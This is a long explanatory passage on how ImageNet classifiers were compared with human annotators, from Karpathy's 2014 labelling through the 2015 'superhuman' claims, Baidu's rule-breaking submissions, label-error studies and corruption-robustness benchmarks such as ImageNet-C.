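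Andrej Karpathy first planned to recruit Mechanical Turk workers to label the images, and then to hire students. The task was too hard even for his labmates, some of whom had worked with the contest's classes for a while. He tried using GoogLeNet's predictions to cut the list from 1,000 classes to about 100, but people still overlooked classes and had error rates as high as 13 to 15 percent.

In the end he trained himself. He practised on 500 validation images and then labelled the 1,500 test images, using the full list. At about one image a minute, all 2,000 would take about 33 hours, and he said he enjoyed only the first 200 or so. He recognised some pictures at once, but a breed of dog or a species of monkey could take him several minutes.

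A second annotator, A2, practised on 100 images, labelled 258 test images, and had an error rate of 12.0 percent. In nearly half of these errors, A2 did not notice that the right class was on the list. Without them, A2's rate would have been about 6 percent, close to A1's, so most of the difference seems to come from how well the annotators knew the list. A1 did not know it perfectly either. His 500 practice images could not include an example of every class, whereas GoogLeNet had trained on at least 732 images of each.

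### A1 against GoogLeNet

On A1's 1,500 images GoogLeNet had a top-5 error of 6.8 percent. Its error on all 100,000 test images was 6.7 percent, so the sample was about as hard as the whole set. The two did as follows:

| | GoogLeNet right | GoogLeNet wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **A1 right** | 1,352 | 72 |
| **A1 wrong** | 46 | 30 |

A1 made 46 + 30 = 76 errors, which is 5.1 percent, and GoogLeNet made 72 + 30 = 102. Russakovsky and colleagues used a z-test to check whether chance could explain the gap. This test divides the difference between two error rates by the typical size of a difference that arises by chance. The average of the two rates is 5.93 percent, so

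$$z = \frac{0.0680 - 0.0507}{\sqrt{0.0593 \times 0.9407 \times \frac{2}{1500}}} \approx 2.0.$$

If A1 and GoogLeNet were equally good, A1 would get a lead this large about 2.2 percent of the time. By the usual standard of 5 percent, the lead is statistically significant.

The z-test treats the two error rates as coming from separate sets of pictures. Because A1 and GoogLeNet labelled the same pictures, a better test uses only the 118 that exactly one of them labelled correctly. A1 was right on 72 of these and GoogLeNet on 46. If they were equally good, each would be right on about 59, and the probability of A1 leading by this much or more would be about 1 percent. The published figure therefore slightly understates the evidence that A1 beat GoogLeNet.

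A1 and GoogLeNet were also both wrong on 30 images, compared with about five if their errors had been unrelated. Some pictures are evidently hard for both people and networks, and a few have labels that nobody could be expected to guess.

### What kinds of mistakes did they make?

Russakovsky and colleagues went through the errors by hand and sorted many of them by cause:

| Cause | A1's 76 errors | GoogLeNet's 102 errors |
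|---|---|---|
| Closely related classes, such as dog breeds | 28 (37%) | 7 (7%) |
| Not aware that the class was on the list | 18 (24%) | |
| 13 example pictures were too few | 4 (5%) | |
| Several listed objects in the picture | 12 (16%) | 24 (24%) |
| Small or thin object | 0 | 22 (21%) |
| Photo filter | 0 | 13 (13%) |
| Drawing, toy, statue or other abstract form | 0 | 6 (6%) |

About five images had wrong labels, which caused roughly as many errors for the human annotator as for GoogLeNet. GoogLeNet also had trouble with extreme close-ups, rotated pictures, partly hidden objects and collages. It could not read text that would have helped it identify an object, such as the words "face powder" on a plain container.

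Fifty of A1's 76 errors (the first three rows) came from not knowing the classes well enough. For example, he might reject "kelpie" for a brown dog because all 13 example kelpies were black. GoogLeNet had seen far more examples and rarely made such mistakes. It more often erred on pictures that people find easy, such as a standing person wearing sunglasses or a person holding a quill. A1 could use the rest of the scene to infer that a few barely visible feathers next to a person's hand were probably a quill, and he never missed an object because it was small.

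The photo filters are an early sign that networks have trouble with distorted images. Thirteen of the images that GoogLeNet got wrong had a filter that changed the contrast and colours, and Russakovsky and colleagues suspected that GoogLeNet was not very robust to these changes. They do not say how many images in the whole sample had filters, so we cannot tell whether GoogLeNet did worse on filtered images than on others. But it did worse on them than A1, who got only one filtered image wrong, and Russakovsky and colleagues did not think that the filter had caused his error. A1 was therefore right on at least 12 of the 13 filtered images that GoogLeNet got wrong.

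That is a small number of pictures, and a filter changes an image much more smoothly than noise does. Russakovsky and colleagues thought developers might fix this weakness fairly easily, along with the trouble with rotations and collages. This was too optimistic for distortions in general, since classifiers with much lower error than GoogLeNet on clean pictures still did badly on noisy and blurred ones years later.

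### The results of 2015

In September 2014, Russakovsky and colleagues predicted that people would soon need a lot of effort, expertise and time to beat the best classifiers. Five months later, two groups reported error rates below 5.1 percent within days of each other. Both used the contest's test server, which stayed open after the 2014 contest ended.

| Date in 2015 | Ensemble | Top-5 test error | Equivalent errors in 1,500 images |
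|---|---|---|---|
| February | PReLU networks, Microsoft | 4.94% | 74 |
| February, days later | Networks with batch normalisation, Google | 4.82% | 72 |
| May | Deep Image, Baidu (broke the server's rules) | 4.58% | 69 |
| December | ResNet, Microsoft | 3.57% | 54 |

The last column converts each error rate to the size of A1's sample, on which he made 76 errors.

Kaiming He and colleagues made the first claim on 6 February, in a paper with "Surpassing Human-Level Performance" in its title. The paper presented the networks that learn a slope for negative values. To their knowledge, it was the first published result to beat the human error rate on this task. The Google result, in *Batch Normalization* (2015), came from an ensemble of six networks.

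Many accounts credit ResNet instead. For example, AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet image classification* (2020) cites the 152-layer ResNet as the system that passed the trained person. But the organisers announced the results of the 2015 contest, which ResNet won, on 10 December, ten months after the PReLU paper (ImageNet, 2015). The mistake is understandable, because ResNet was the first contest winner to get below 5.1 percent, and a single ResNet could do it, whereas the earlier results below that rate all needed ensembles. The best single network before it, Baidu's, had an error of 5.40 percent.

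In the PReLU paper, Kaiming He and colleagues explained that the human figure came from one well-trained annotator, who had 13 example pictures per class and labelled 1,500 images. *Batch Normalization* is less precise, comparing its result with the accuracy of "human raters", in the plural. The public version of Karpathy's own labelling page also uses the plural, crediting the 5.1 percent to "our best annotators", although only one person achieved it.

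Kaiming He and colleagues also cautioned that their result "does not indicate that machine vision outperforms human vision on object recognition in general". They noted that machines still made obvious errors on everyday categories, such as those in PASCAL VOC, in cases that are trivial for people.

The ensemble's accuracy varied widely between classes. It made no top-5 errors in 113 of the 1,000 classes, and it could name a coucal, a komondor and a yellow lady's slipper, which most people would call a bird, a dog and a flower. But it was wrong on 49 percent of the images labelled "letter opener", 38 percent of those labelled "spotlight" and 36 percent of those labelled "restaurant". For one restaurant picture, its five guesses were goblet, plate, candle, red wine and dining table. A restaurant could reasonably contain all of these, so some of the errors have more to do with the single listed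 label than with poor recognition. He and colleagues thought that others, especially among the spotlights, came from a failure to understand the context.

### Baidu's extra submissions

Baidu, the Chinese search company, reported the 4.58 percent in May. *Deep Image* (Wu, Yan and colleagues, 2015) describes an ensemble of six networks and a supercomputer with 144 GPUs that the company had built for such work. The researchers altered the training images much more heavily than earlier teams had, adding colour casts, darkened edges and lens distortion. They pointed out that most filters in popular photo apps combine colour casts and darkened edges, so the training covered filtered photos, one of GoogLeNet's weak points. They claimed that this made the system more robust, but their evidence was a few phone photographs that it had recognised.

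The paper also claimed to exceed human performance, but within weeks the result was in doubt because of how the team had used the test server.

The server accepted two submissions a week from each team. Since the test labels were secret, the limit kept teams from using the scores to tune their networks to the test images. In a statement on 2 June, ImageNet (2015) reported that a Baidu team had used at least 30 accounts to make at least 200 submissions between 28 November 2014 and 13 May 2015, including more than 40 during five days in March. The rules would have allowed about 48 over the whole period.

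The organisers explained two ways this could help. A team can submit many versions of nearly the same system and report the one that happens to score best. It can also use the test scores to decide which methods to develop further, a choice it should base only on the training and validation images.

The first advantage is small on a test set this large. With 100,000 images, chance typically moves an error rate near 4.6 percent by about 0.07 points. If 200 equally good systems were tested, the luckiest would have a measured error rate roughly 0.18 points below its true rate, and the gap would be smaller if the systems tended to fail on the same pictures. Baidu's lead over Google was 0.24 points, so luck probably does not explain all of it. The second advantage could be larger, but its size can't be determined from the published scores. In February, He and colleagues had listed Baidu's best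 error rate as 5.98 percent, which means that much of the improvement came while the team was exceeding the limit.

The organisers told the team that its results were not directly comparable with those of others. They asked it not to submit anything to the server or the contest for 12 months. The team apologised for what it called a mistake. VentureBeat reported that the team had also added a note about the submissions to its paper. Baidu later dismissed the team's leader. Chen reported in the *South China Morning Post* that the company had found that the leader told junior engineers to go over the limit.

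The Baidu case does not affect the date when classifiers first passed the human error rate, because the Microsoft and Google ensembles had already done so in February. The BBC's *Chinese search giant Baidu disqualified from AI test* swaps their error rates, giving Google 4.94 percent and Microsoft 4.8.

### Was 4.94 percent really better than 5.1?

A1's error rate is an estimate from 1,500 pictures. With a different random sample he would have had a slightly different score, even if he had been exactly as good. The standard error measures how much such scores typically vary. For an error rate *p* on *n* images it is

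$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.0507 \times 0.9493}{1500}} \approx 0.0057,$$

or 0.57 percentage points. A 95 percent confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate:

$$5.07 \pm 1.96 \times 0.57 \approx 4.0 \text{ to } 6.2 \text{ percent}.$$

In A1's sample, this interval is between 59 and 93 errors. The PReLU ensemble's 4.94 percent corresponds to 74 errors, only two fewer than A1 made, which is far too small a difference to show whether the ensemble was better or worse. The Google and Baidu results are also inside the interval. ResNet's 3.57 percent corresponds to 54 errors and is outside it, so December was the first time in 2015 that one could reasonably say an ensemble had beaten A1 at this task.

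Almost all the uncertainty is in A1's error rate. The ensembles labelled 100,000 images, so their standard errors are below 0.1 percentage points. A better comparison would have used the ensembles' answers on A1's 1,500 images and counted the disagreements, as one can for GoogLeNet, but the papers from Microsoft and Google give error rates only for the whole test set.

### A different person gives a different date

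The confidence interval allows for the choice of pictures, but not for the choice of person. The date at which classifiers became "better than humans" depends heavily on whose error rate one uses:

| Person or group | Top-5 error | First result below it |
|---|---|---|
| Median of five untrained people | 19% | AlexNet, 2012 (16.42%) |
| A2 | 12.0% | Clarifai, 2013 (11.74%) |
| A1 | 5.1% | PReLU ensemble, February 2015 (4.94%) |
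| A1 and A2, if either was right | 2.4% | SENet, 2017 (2.25%) |

The first row comes from AI Impacts, a project that studies how quickly AI improves. Five people, some from the project and some friends of theirs, used Karpathy's public labelling page with no time limit. Their error rates ranged from 11 to 26 percent. They were not a random sample, but their results show how badly people do before they know the list of categories.

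The date when a classifier first passed A2 is uncertain, because A2's error rate of 12.0 percent is based on only 258 images and its 95 percent interval runs from about 8 to 16 percent. Clarifai's result is well inside that interval. GoogLeNet's 6.66 percent in 2014 was the first winning result that was clearly better than A2's.

The last row uses the 204 images that both annotators labelled. Both were right on 174, only A1 on 19, only A2 on 6, and neither on 5. Russakovsky and colleagues counted an image as correct if at least one annotator got it right, which gives an error rate of 5 in 204. They called this an "optimistic" human classifier and took it as a hint that groups of people could do better than individuals.

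The pair's 2.4 percent is a generous estimate. The images were easier than average, since GoogLeNet's error on them was 4.9 percent instead of 6.8, and the two people had up to ten guesses between them, while an ensemble of networks has to agree on five. The estimate also rests on only five errors, so its 95 percent interval runs from about 1 to 5.6 percent, which includes A1's own score. It therefore gives very little reason to say that classifiers passed humans in 2017 rather than 2015.

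On 14 February 2015, after the first two ensembles had beaten his error rate, Karpathy made his own estimate of how low a group of people could get. "Human accuracy is not a point," he wrote. He described a curve along which people reach lower error rates with more effort and expertise, and he regarded himself and his less patient labmates as two points on it. From the types of errors he had made, he guessed that a group of very dedicated experts might get down to 3 percent, with about 2 percent as an optimistic limit.

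The error counts make this plausible. If A1 had known every class on the list, he would have made 18 fewer errors, for an error rate of 3.9 percent. If experts on dogs, birds and other difficult groups had also prevented the 28 errors between closely related classes, 30 errors would have remained, or 2.0 percent. More than half of those would have come from wrong labels and pictures with several objects, where expertise helps little.

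The contest winners passed the 3 percent estimate of human error in 2016, when Trimps-Soushen had an error of 2.99 percent, but they never reached the 2 percent estimate. The last winner's error was 2.25 percent. Both estimates are guesses about people who had not taken the test. Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*, later gave the test to five trained people, after reviewers had recorded all the acceptable labels for each picture.

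## Were classifiers better than people once the labels were checked?

The 2015 results used one label per image, and that label often leaves out other correct answers or is wrong. From 2018 on, several research groups reviewed the images and recorded every label they considered acceptable. By these labels, well-trained people were clearly more accurate than the 2015 networks. The best networks caught up with people sometime between 2020 and 2022, though the 2020 networks still did much worse than people on a new set of photographs.

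### What is wrong with the listed label

Many pictures show objects from more than one class, and the label may name a minor one. Shankar and colleagues describe a photograph labelled "picket fence" with the fence in the background and a groom, a gown and a bow tie in front.

Some classes also overlap. A "tusker" is any animal with visible tusks, so an African elephant with tusks belongs in both "tusker" and "African elephant", and a warthog is a tusker too. Other pairs are practically duplicates that can't be told apart with any amount of skill. In *Are we done with ImageNet?*, Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020) point to "sunglass" and "sunglasses", and "missile" and "projectile, missile".

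Other labels are plain mistakes. Beyer and colleagues found a school bus labelled "passenger car" and a feather boa labelled "quill". A worker who checks one class at a time can accept either label. Volkov and colleagues found a sidewinder, a North American snake, labelled "Saharan horned viper", which looks almost the same. They confirmed the mistake by tracing the photograph to a wildlife biologist in Utah.

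Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022), in *When does dough become a bagel?*, looked for validation images that also appear in the training set. They found 797 exact copies, each labelled differently in the two sets, so a network that had memorised the training set perfectly would get all 797 wrong.

### Multi-label accuracy

Top-1 accuracy is too strict for such pictures, while top-5 accuracy allows for them but is too lenient elsewhere. The list has five turtle classes (mud turtle, box turtle, loggerhead, leatherback and terrapin), so a program that can recognise a turtle but cannot tell the kinds apart can name all five and always be right.

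Multi-label accuracy goes back to a single guess and accepts more answers. If $L_i$ is the set of labels that reviewers accept for image *i*, and $c_{i1}$ is the classifier's first guess, then over *N* images

$$\text{multi-label accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\big[c_{i1}\in L_i\big],$$

where the bracket is worth 1 if the guess is in the set and 0 if it is not. Shankar and colleagues compared the measures on 72 networks. Multi-label accuracy was typically 8.9 points higher than top-1 accuracy and 7.4 points lower than top-5 accuracy (both medians).

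The ranking of the networks hardly changed, so the old measures still work for comparing networks. They are less fair to people, because a network can learn which of several correct labels ImageNet tends to list, and a person who has not studied thousands of ImageNet labels cannot. For the class "desktop computer", whose pictures usually also show a monitor, a keyboard and a desk, Beyer and colleagues report that a program picking one of the correct labels at random would match the listed one about 30 percent of the time. Two leading networks of 2020 matched it 71 percent of the time.

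### Five people and 2,000 pictures

Shankar and colleagues began their study in November 2018. Three of them, whom the paper calls A, B and C, collected the 72 networks' first guesses on 40,683 images, 20,000 from the original validation set and the rest from the three versions of ImageNetV2. Over three months, they judged each of the 182,597 distinct predictions right or wrong. They found that 18.2 percent of the validation images had more than one correct label, and that those images had 2.3 correct labels on average.

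In October 2019, A, B and C, joined by newcomers D and E, started training for the test on other validation images. They practiced on groups such as terriers, monkeys and stingrays, with immediate feedback on each answer. They also wrote a 400-page guide covering 431 classes, and a dog-show judge with 20 years of experience helped with the hardest breeds. During the test they could look at the guide and at 100 training pictures per class, compared with 13 per class for the 2014 annotators.

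The test began about nine weeks later, with 1,000 original validation images and 1,000 from ImageNetV2 shuffled together. The median time per image was 26 seconds, but a few images took up to 40 minutes, so the median total was 36 hours, or over a minute per image. Afterwards the group also reviewed the people's answers, since a person might correctly name something that no network had. They mixed in network predictions so that the reviewers could not assume an answer was a person's, and they added labels to 531 of the 2,000 images.

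These are the multi-label accuracies, in percent:

| | Original | ImageNetV2 | Change | Objects only, original | Objects only, ImageNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person A | 91.9 | 91.1 | −0.8 | 97.0 | 96.7 |
| Person B | 94.7 | 93.9 | −0.8 | 98.3 | 97.8 |
| Person C | 96.2 | 96.7 | +0.5 | 99.1 | 99.8 |
| Person D | 95.7 | 94.8 | −0.9 | 98.8 | 98.4 |
| Person E | 97.3 | 96.5 | −0.7 | 98.8 | 97.0 |
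| ResNet-50 | 84.2 | 75.7 | −8.4 | 82.5 | 72.8 |
| AdvProp | 93.6 | 88.3 | −5.3 | 92.3 | 86.7 |
| FixRes | 95.5 | 89.6 | −5.9 | 95.0 | 89.1 |

Because of rounding, some changes differ by 0.1 from the difference between the columns beside them. ResNet-50 is a residual network with 50 layers. AdvProp is a newer network trained partly on adversarial examples, and FixRes is a very large one trained on a billion Instagram pictures before it was trained on ImageNet.

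Shankar and colleagues put the five people 3 to 9 points above the networks of early 2015, when the first claims of superhuman accuracy appeared. That implies a multi-label accuracy of 88 or 89 percent for those networks. The claims came from ensembles, but averaging would have added only a point or so, too little to match even Person A, so the "superhuman" networks were worse than all five people. Karpathy might still not have beaten those networks under the new scoring, because the five had prepared far more thoroughly than he had.

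FixRes did better than A and B but worse than C, D and E. E beat it by 1.8 points. If the two were equally good, the probability of a lead like this would be 3.7 percent, according to a test that uses only the images that exactly one of them got right. The evidence is weaker than that figure suggests, because E was the best of five people and there were five chances of finding such a lead. Shankar and colleagues say in their abstract that the latest models are on par with the best person, which seems fair.

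People and networks had trouble with different pictures. On the 590 classes of inanimate objects, the best person scored above 99 percent on both the original set and ImageNetV2, while the best network scored 95 percent on the original and 89 percent on ImageNetV2. All five people missed the same ten images, nine of dogs and one of a monkey. All 72 networks missed the same 27 images, 19 of them of objects such as a cup and a nail. Only two images, both of dogs, were missed by every person and every network.

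### The drop on ImageNetV2

The five people did about as well on ImageNetV2 as on the original images, while the three networks in the table scored 5.3 to 8.4 points lower. This rules out the simplest explanation of the drop, that the new photographs are harder to recognise for people and networks alike.

Recht and colleagues measured a drop of 11 to 14 points in top-1 accuracy. Some of it comes from the labels, since roughly half disappears when a network gets credit for any correct label. *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking* (2024) goes further and attributes the drop to pictures with several valid labels.

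Wrong labels also seem to be more common in ImageNetV2. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) ran 66 classifiers on both sets and picked out the images that all of them got wrong, which made up 3.8 percent of the original set and 7.3 percent of ImageNetV2. People who had relabelled the images judged the label wrong for 61 percent of these images in the original set and 67 percent in ImageNetV2. Multiplying these figures gives 2.3 percent of all original images and 4.9 percent of all ImageNetV2 images, so wrong labels on these images alone could explain about 2.5 points of the fall in top-1 accuracy. The estimate is rough because a different team relabelled each set.

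Volkov and colleagues examined images on which GPT-5.4 and SigLIP2-g, two models that tend to make different mistakes, give the same answer. This shared answer conflicted with the corrected labels for 4.7 percent of such images in the original set, and with the listed labels for 11.2 percent in ImageNetV2. If the models are equally reliable on both sets, which is the point in dispute, at least 436 of the 10,000 labels in ImageNetV2 are wrong.

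Label errors cannot explain the whole drop, because Shankar and colleagues also checked the labels on ImageNetV2, and the networks still lost 5 to 8 points. According to a later analysis cited by Beyer and colleagues, the drop came from a statistical bias in how Recht's team selected the new images. That may well be right, but such a bias would have to favour pictures that are harder for networks but no harder for people.

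### How far can one trust the comparison?

All five test-takers were authors of the paper. A, B and C had seen the test images during the first review, then stayed away from the data for six months to forget the answers. D and E had never seen the images and still scored higher than FixRes, so memory doesn't explain why people did well.

A more serious problem is that the same five people decided which answers were correct. If they shared a mistaken idea of how to tell two breeds of terrier apart, that mistake would raise their scores and lower the networks'. They could not look up their own answers during the final review, but this would not correct a mistake they all shared. The problem should matter less for objects, where class boundaries are clearer and people had their largest lead.

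The sample was also small, at 1,000 images. The 95 percent interval for E, 96.0 to 98.2 percent, overlaps the one for FixRes, 94.0 to 96.7 percent. On ImageNetV2, however, the intervals for C, D and E lie entirely above the one for FixRes. The evidence that people did better on the new photographs is therefore much stronger than the evidence that anyone beat the best network on the old ones.

Finally, the human scores came from determined specialists who spent nine weeks learning the 1,000 classes, which few people would do. Shankar and colleagues guessed that even longer training would have raised the scores. They left open whether untrained people would do equally well on both sets.

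### How many labels are wrong?

The organisers estimated that 0.3 percent of the labels were wrong, based on five errors in 1,500 test images. Given sampling error alone, the true rate could be between about 0.1 and 0.8 percent. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) estimated that at least 6 percent of the labels in the validation set were wrong.

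They first had a program look for suspicious labels. Their method, confident learning, uses a network's probabilities to estimate how often images with one label really belong to another class. This gives an expected number of errors, and the program flags that many images, starting with those where the network most strongly prefers a different class. It flagged 5,440 of the 50,000 validation images. Five Mechanical Turk workers then looked at each one and said whether it showed the listed label, the network's suggestion, both or neither. Northcutt and colleagues counted a label as an error if fewer than three of the five workers chose it as the answer:

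| What most workers saw | Images |
|---|---|
| The network's suggestion only | 1,428 |
| Both | 597 |
| Neither | 293 |
| No majority for any answer | 598 |
| **Total** | **2,916 (5.8% of the validation set)** |

The organisers had counted a label as wrong only if its object was missing from the picture. Two rows clearly meet that definition, "the network's suggestion only" and "neither", and together they come to 1,721 images, or 3.4 percent. The different definitions therefore explain a good part of the gap, but the rate is still about ten times the organisers' figure. Part of the remaining gap probably comes from fine distinctions, since a checker who is not a dog expert will accept many wrong breeds. The Mechanical Turk workers were not experts either and may have rejected some correct labels. However, nobody checked the 44,560 images that the program had not flagged, so Northcutt and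 colleagues call their figure a minimum.

Two other groups relabelled the whole validation set. Beyer and colleagues used the predictions of six networks to propose labels. They kept the listed label where all six networks agreed with it, which left 24,889 images for people to judge. Five raters judged each of these images, with up to eight proposed labels shown side by side so that they could compare, for example, "passenger car" with "school bus". The resulting set, called ReaL for "reassessed labels", has 57,553 labels for 46,837 images and none for the other 3,163.

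Volkov and colleagues published their set, ReImageNet, in 2026. They trained seven people, gave them related classes in groups, and let them study each class before labelling anything. The annotators drew a box around every object from the 1,000 classes that they noticed straight away. The instructions had first asked for every visible object, but that made the labels depend on how long each annotator was willing to search. By their count, 6,036 labels are wrong. Of those images, 1,886 contain nothing from any ImageNet class, 2,763 contain one other class, and 1,387 contain several others.

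| Labels checked by | Share of listed labels wrong | What counted as wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Organisers | 0.3% | the object is not in the picture |
| Northcutt and colleagues | at least 5.8% | fewer than three of five workers chose the listed label |
| Volkov and colleagues | 12% | the class is not among the objects the annotators noticed |
| Beyer and colleagues (Guo's count) | 15.7% | raters did not accept the class, or accepted none |

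The 15.7 percent is probably too high, because it includes the 3,163 images without a label, and raters may have been unsure about many of these. Guo also found that ReaL and ReImageNet agree on whether the listed label is right for only 86 percent of the images. These figures imply that the listed label is wrong according to both sets for about 6 percent of the images, which is close to the figure from Northcutt and colleagues. One could take this 6 percent as the share of labels that are wrong by almost any standard, while for another 14 percent, whether the label is wrong depends on which set one uses.

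ReaL also gave a first sign that networks were becoming more accurate than the original labels. Beyer and colleagues examined cases where a network disagreed with the listed label and the raters had accepted only one of the two. The raters had usually accepted the listed label over the answers of early networks, but they more often accepted the answers of the best networks of 2020. However, accuracy on the new labels was rising more slowly than accuracy on the old ones. Each extra point on the old labels came with 0.86 points on the new ones among the weaker half of the networks, but only 0.51 among the stronger half. The rest of the gain presumably came from better predicting the quirks of ImageNet's original labeling.

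### The mistakes that were left in 2022

Vasudevan and colleagues examined one by one the mistakes of ViT-3B, a Google vision transformer with three billion weights. On the part of the validation set that Shankar and colleagues had reviewed, the network had a multi-label accuracy of 96.3 percent and made 676 apparent mistakes. At that accuracy, the few remaining errors decide how a network compares with people.

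Of those 676 answers, 221 were ones that no earlier network had given, so nobody had judged them. A panel of five reviewers discussed every case on which they disagreed. In one picture, the network had answered "taxi" for a yellow car with no sign on it. The panel identified the city from a bridge in the background, searched for pictures of its taxis, and found the same model of car with the same style of number plate, which showed that the network's answer was right.

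The panel cleared the network in 44 percent of the 676 cases, either because its answer was correct or because the picture or label was too unclear to judge. This raised its accuracy to 97.9 percent. Of the roughly 380 remaining mistakes, the panel classed 155 (about 40 percent) as major, meaning that a person who knew the classes would find them obviously wrong. For example, the network labeled some pieces of dough "jigsaw puzzle." Mistaking a kuvasz for a Great Pyrenees, another big white dog, counted as minor. Major mistakes made up about a quarter of the original 676 cases and affected fewer than one picture in a hundred.

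Guo's shared failures are consistent with this. Besides the 61 percent with a wrong label, 26 percent had a correct label but showed several objects. Only 11 percent, or 204 images, showed one correctly labelled object that none of the 66 classifiers could name. Less strict selections contain a smaller share of wrong labels. Among the images that a single ResNet-50 gets wrong, the share is 28 percent. Guo also checked two published tests that were meant to be hard and were built from pictures that networks fail on. In ImageNet-Hard, about 36 percent of the labels were wrong. In a sample from ImageNet-A, for which people had picked out clear pictures of single objects, only about 10 percent were wrong, no more than in ImageNet itself.

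Vasudevan and colleagues also repeated the comparison with people. They took the 1,000 original images from the 2020 test and rescored Person E's answers with their corrected labels. The second network is Greedy Soups, which averages the weights of several trained versions of one network.

| | All classes | Animals and other organisms | Objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-3B | 97.8% | 97.4% | 98.1% |
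| Greedy Soups | 98.6% | 98.4% | 98.8% |
| Person E | 97.4% | 95.4% | 99.0% |

Both networks beat the best person, E, overall, which no network had done before on this measure. The sample has one image per class, so the lead of Greedy Soups amounts to 12 images, and it comes entirely from animals and other organisms. On the 590 objects, E was ahead by about one image, a difference too small to be meaningful.

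Greedy Soups' lead of 1.2 points over E is narrow. If one treats the two scores as separate samples, the standard error of the difference is about 0.6 points, which puts the lead at the edge of statistical significance. The panel also reviewed the networks' mistakes but not E's. If a review had cleared 44 percent of E's mistakes too, E's error would have fallen from 2.6 percent to about 1.5, almost the same as the 1.4 percent of Greedy Soups. That assumption is generous to E, since many of E's mistakes were on animals and were probably real. Even so, "level with the best person" describes the 2022 result better than "superhuman".

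### What the relabelling of 2026 adds

The 2026 studies did not retest people, but they show how current models score on checked labels. EVA-02, the classifier with the highest top-1 accuracy, gets 96.3 percent on the labels from Shankar and colleagues, the same as ViT-3B got before its mistakes were reviewed. Classifiers seem to have improved little on this measure since 2022, when there was already little room to improve.

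General-purpose models are further behind. GPT-5.4 scores 78.2 percent on the same labels, compared with Person A's 91.9. Part of the gap arises because GPT-5.4 gave free-text answers, which a separate text model then matched to classes.

Such models do better at checking other people's labels. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (2026), an earlier stage of the ReImageNet work, covered 625 classes and left out most of the wildlife that only experts can identify. Volkov and colleagues report that when the annotators went back to a set of difficult images on which their labels differed from the answers of GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, they accepted the model's answer, at least in part, about half the time. Guo used two newer models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, to look for wrong labels in a random sample of 292 images, treating ReImageNet's labels as correct. When both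 models flagged a label, it was wrong 68 percent of the time, and these shared flags caught 47 percent of the wrong labels. The corresponding figures for ReaL, which relied on crowd workers, were 36 and 56 percent. These percentages are rough because the sample had only about 32 wrong labels, but the models look at least as good as the crowd workers at this task.

Who reviewed the labels now affects a score more than whether a person or a good network classified the images. EVA-02 scores 96.3 percent on the labels from Shankar and colleagues, but 91.2 percent on ReImageNet's labels for the same images. EVA-02 may have learned to repeat ImageNet's mistakes, which would explain some of the five-point difference. Some may also come from errors by the annotators, who were not wildlife experts and worked with suggestions from other models. By comparison, Greedy Soups led Person E by 1.2 points,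 and nobody has yet scored Person E's answers against ReImageNet's labels.

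## How is robustness to noise and corruption measured?

Nearly all the error rates given so far come from clean photographs. Error rates on degraded photographs depend heavily on which kinds of damage the tester chooses and how severe they are.

### Early tests

Dodge and Karam (2016), in *Understanding How Image Quality Affects Deep Neural Networks*, took ten validation images from each of the 1,000 classes and varied five distortions one at a time: Gaussian noise, blur, reduced contrast, JPEG compression and JPEG2000 compression. They raised the noise's standard deviation from 10 to 100 in steps of 10, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 255. They tested four networks, including versions of AlexNet, VGG and GoogLeNet.

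All four networks coped well with lower contrast, and with compression until the image quality was very poor. Noise and blur reduced accuracy much more. At a noise level of 90, the networks' average accuracy was below 20 percent. Dodge and Karam write that people could still recognise the pictures easily, but they did not test this with people.

A year later, Hosseini, Xiao and Poovendran (2017) tested a commercial service that labels any picture in *Google's Cloud Vision API Is Not Robust To Noise*. They used impulse noise, which turns random pixel values fully dark or fully bright. They started with 5 percent of the values and raised the share by 5 percentage points at a time until the service returned completely different labels. The service labeled a teapot "biology" at 10 percent noise and an airplane "bird" at 20 percent. Across 100 ImageNet pictures, the noise needed to change the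 labels averaged 14.25 percent, and 35 percent was enough for all of them.

Readers can't tell from these two papers whether Google's service was more robust than, say, VGG, because Dodge and Karam fixed the amount of noise and measured accuracy, while Hosseini and colleagues measured how much noise it took to make the service fail. They also used different noise and different lists of labels. As long as every group designed its own test, a group could also choose, even unintentionally, distortions that its own method handled well.

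### What is in ImageNet-C?

Hendrycks and Dietterich built ImageNet-C so that everyone could run the same test. It has 15 corruptions in four families. The number after each corruption in the table is AlexNet's top-1 error in percent, averaged over five severity levels. AlexNet's error on clean images is 43.5 percent.

| Family | Corruptions |
|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian noise (88.6), shot noise (89.4), impulse noise (92.3) |
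| Blur | defocus (82.0), frosted glass (82.6), motion (78.6), zoom (79.8) |
| Weather | snow (86.7), frost (82.7), fog (81.9), brightness (56.5) |
| Digital | contrast (85.3), elastic transformation (64.6), pixelation (71.8), JPEG compression (60.7) |

Zoom blur imitates a camera moving quickly towards the object, and an elastic transformation stretches or squeezes small regions of the picture. Where possible, the program varies the corruption from image to image, so every fog cloud is different. Each corruption has five levels of severity, and Hendrycks and Dietterich describe the range of damage as "from negligible to pulverizing". Applying all 15 corruptions at every level produces 75 damaged versions of each of the 50,000 validation images, or 3.75 million images in total.

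ImageNet-C is meant to measure how a classifier copes with kinds of damage it has not met before, much as people cope with a new Instagram filter, so researchers should not train a network on the corruptions in the test. In an earlier version of the paper, *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* (2018), Hendrycks and Dietterich ruled out training on any of the 75 test corruptions. In the 2019 version they only discourage it, and ask researchers who do it to say so clearly. They allow training with other distortions, such as uniform noise, and with ordinary cropping and mirroring. They also provide four extra corruptions, one per family, for checking a method during development: speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter (rain or mud on the lens) and changes in colour saturation.

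It is easy to accidentally train a network on the same corruptions used to test it. Fischer and Alemi (2020), in *CEB Improves Model Robustness*, trained networks on CIFAR-10 with AutoAugment, a ready-made collection of image alterations. They did not know at the time that AutoAugment changes brightness and contrast, two of the corruptions in the small-image version of the test. They warned readers not to compare those results directly with other people's.

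### Three kinds of noise

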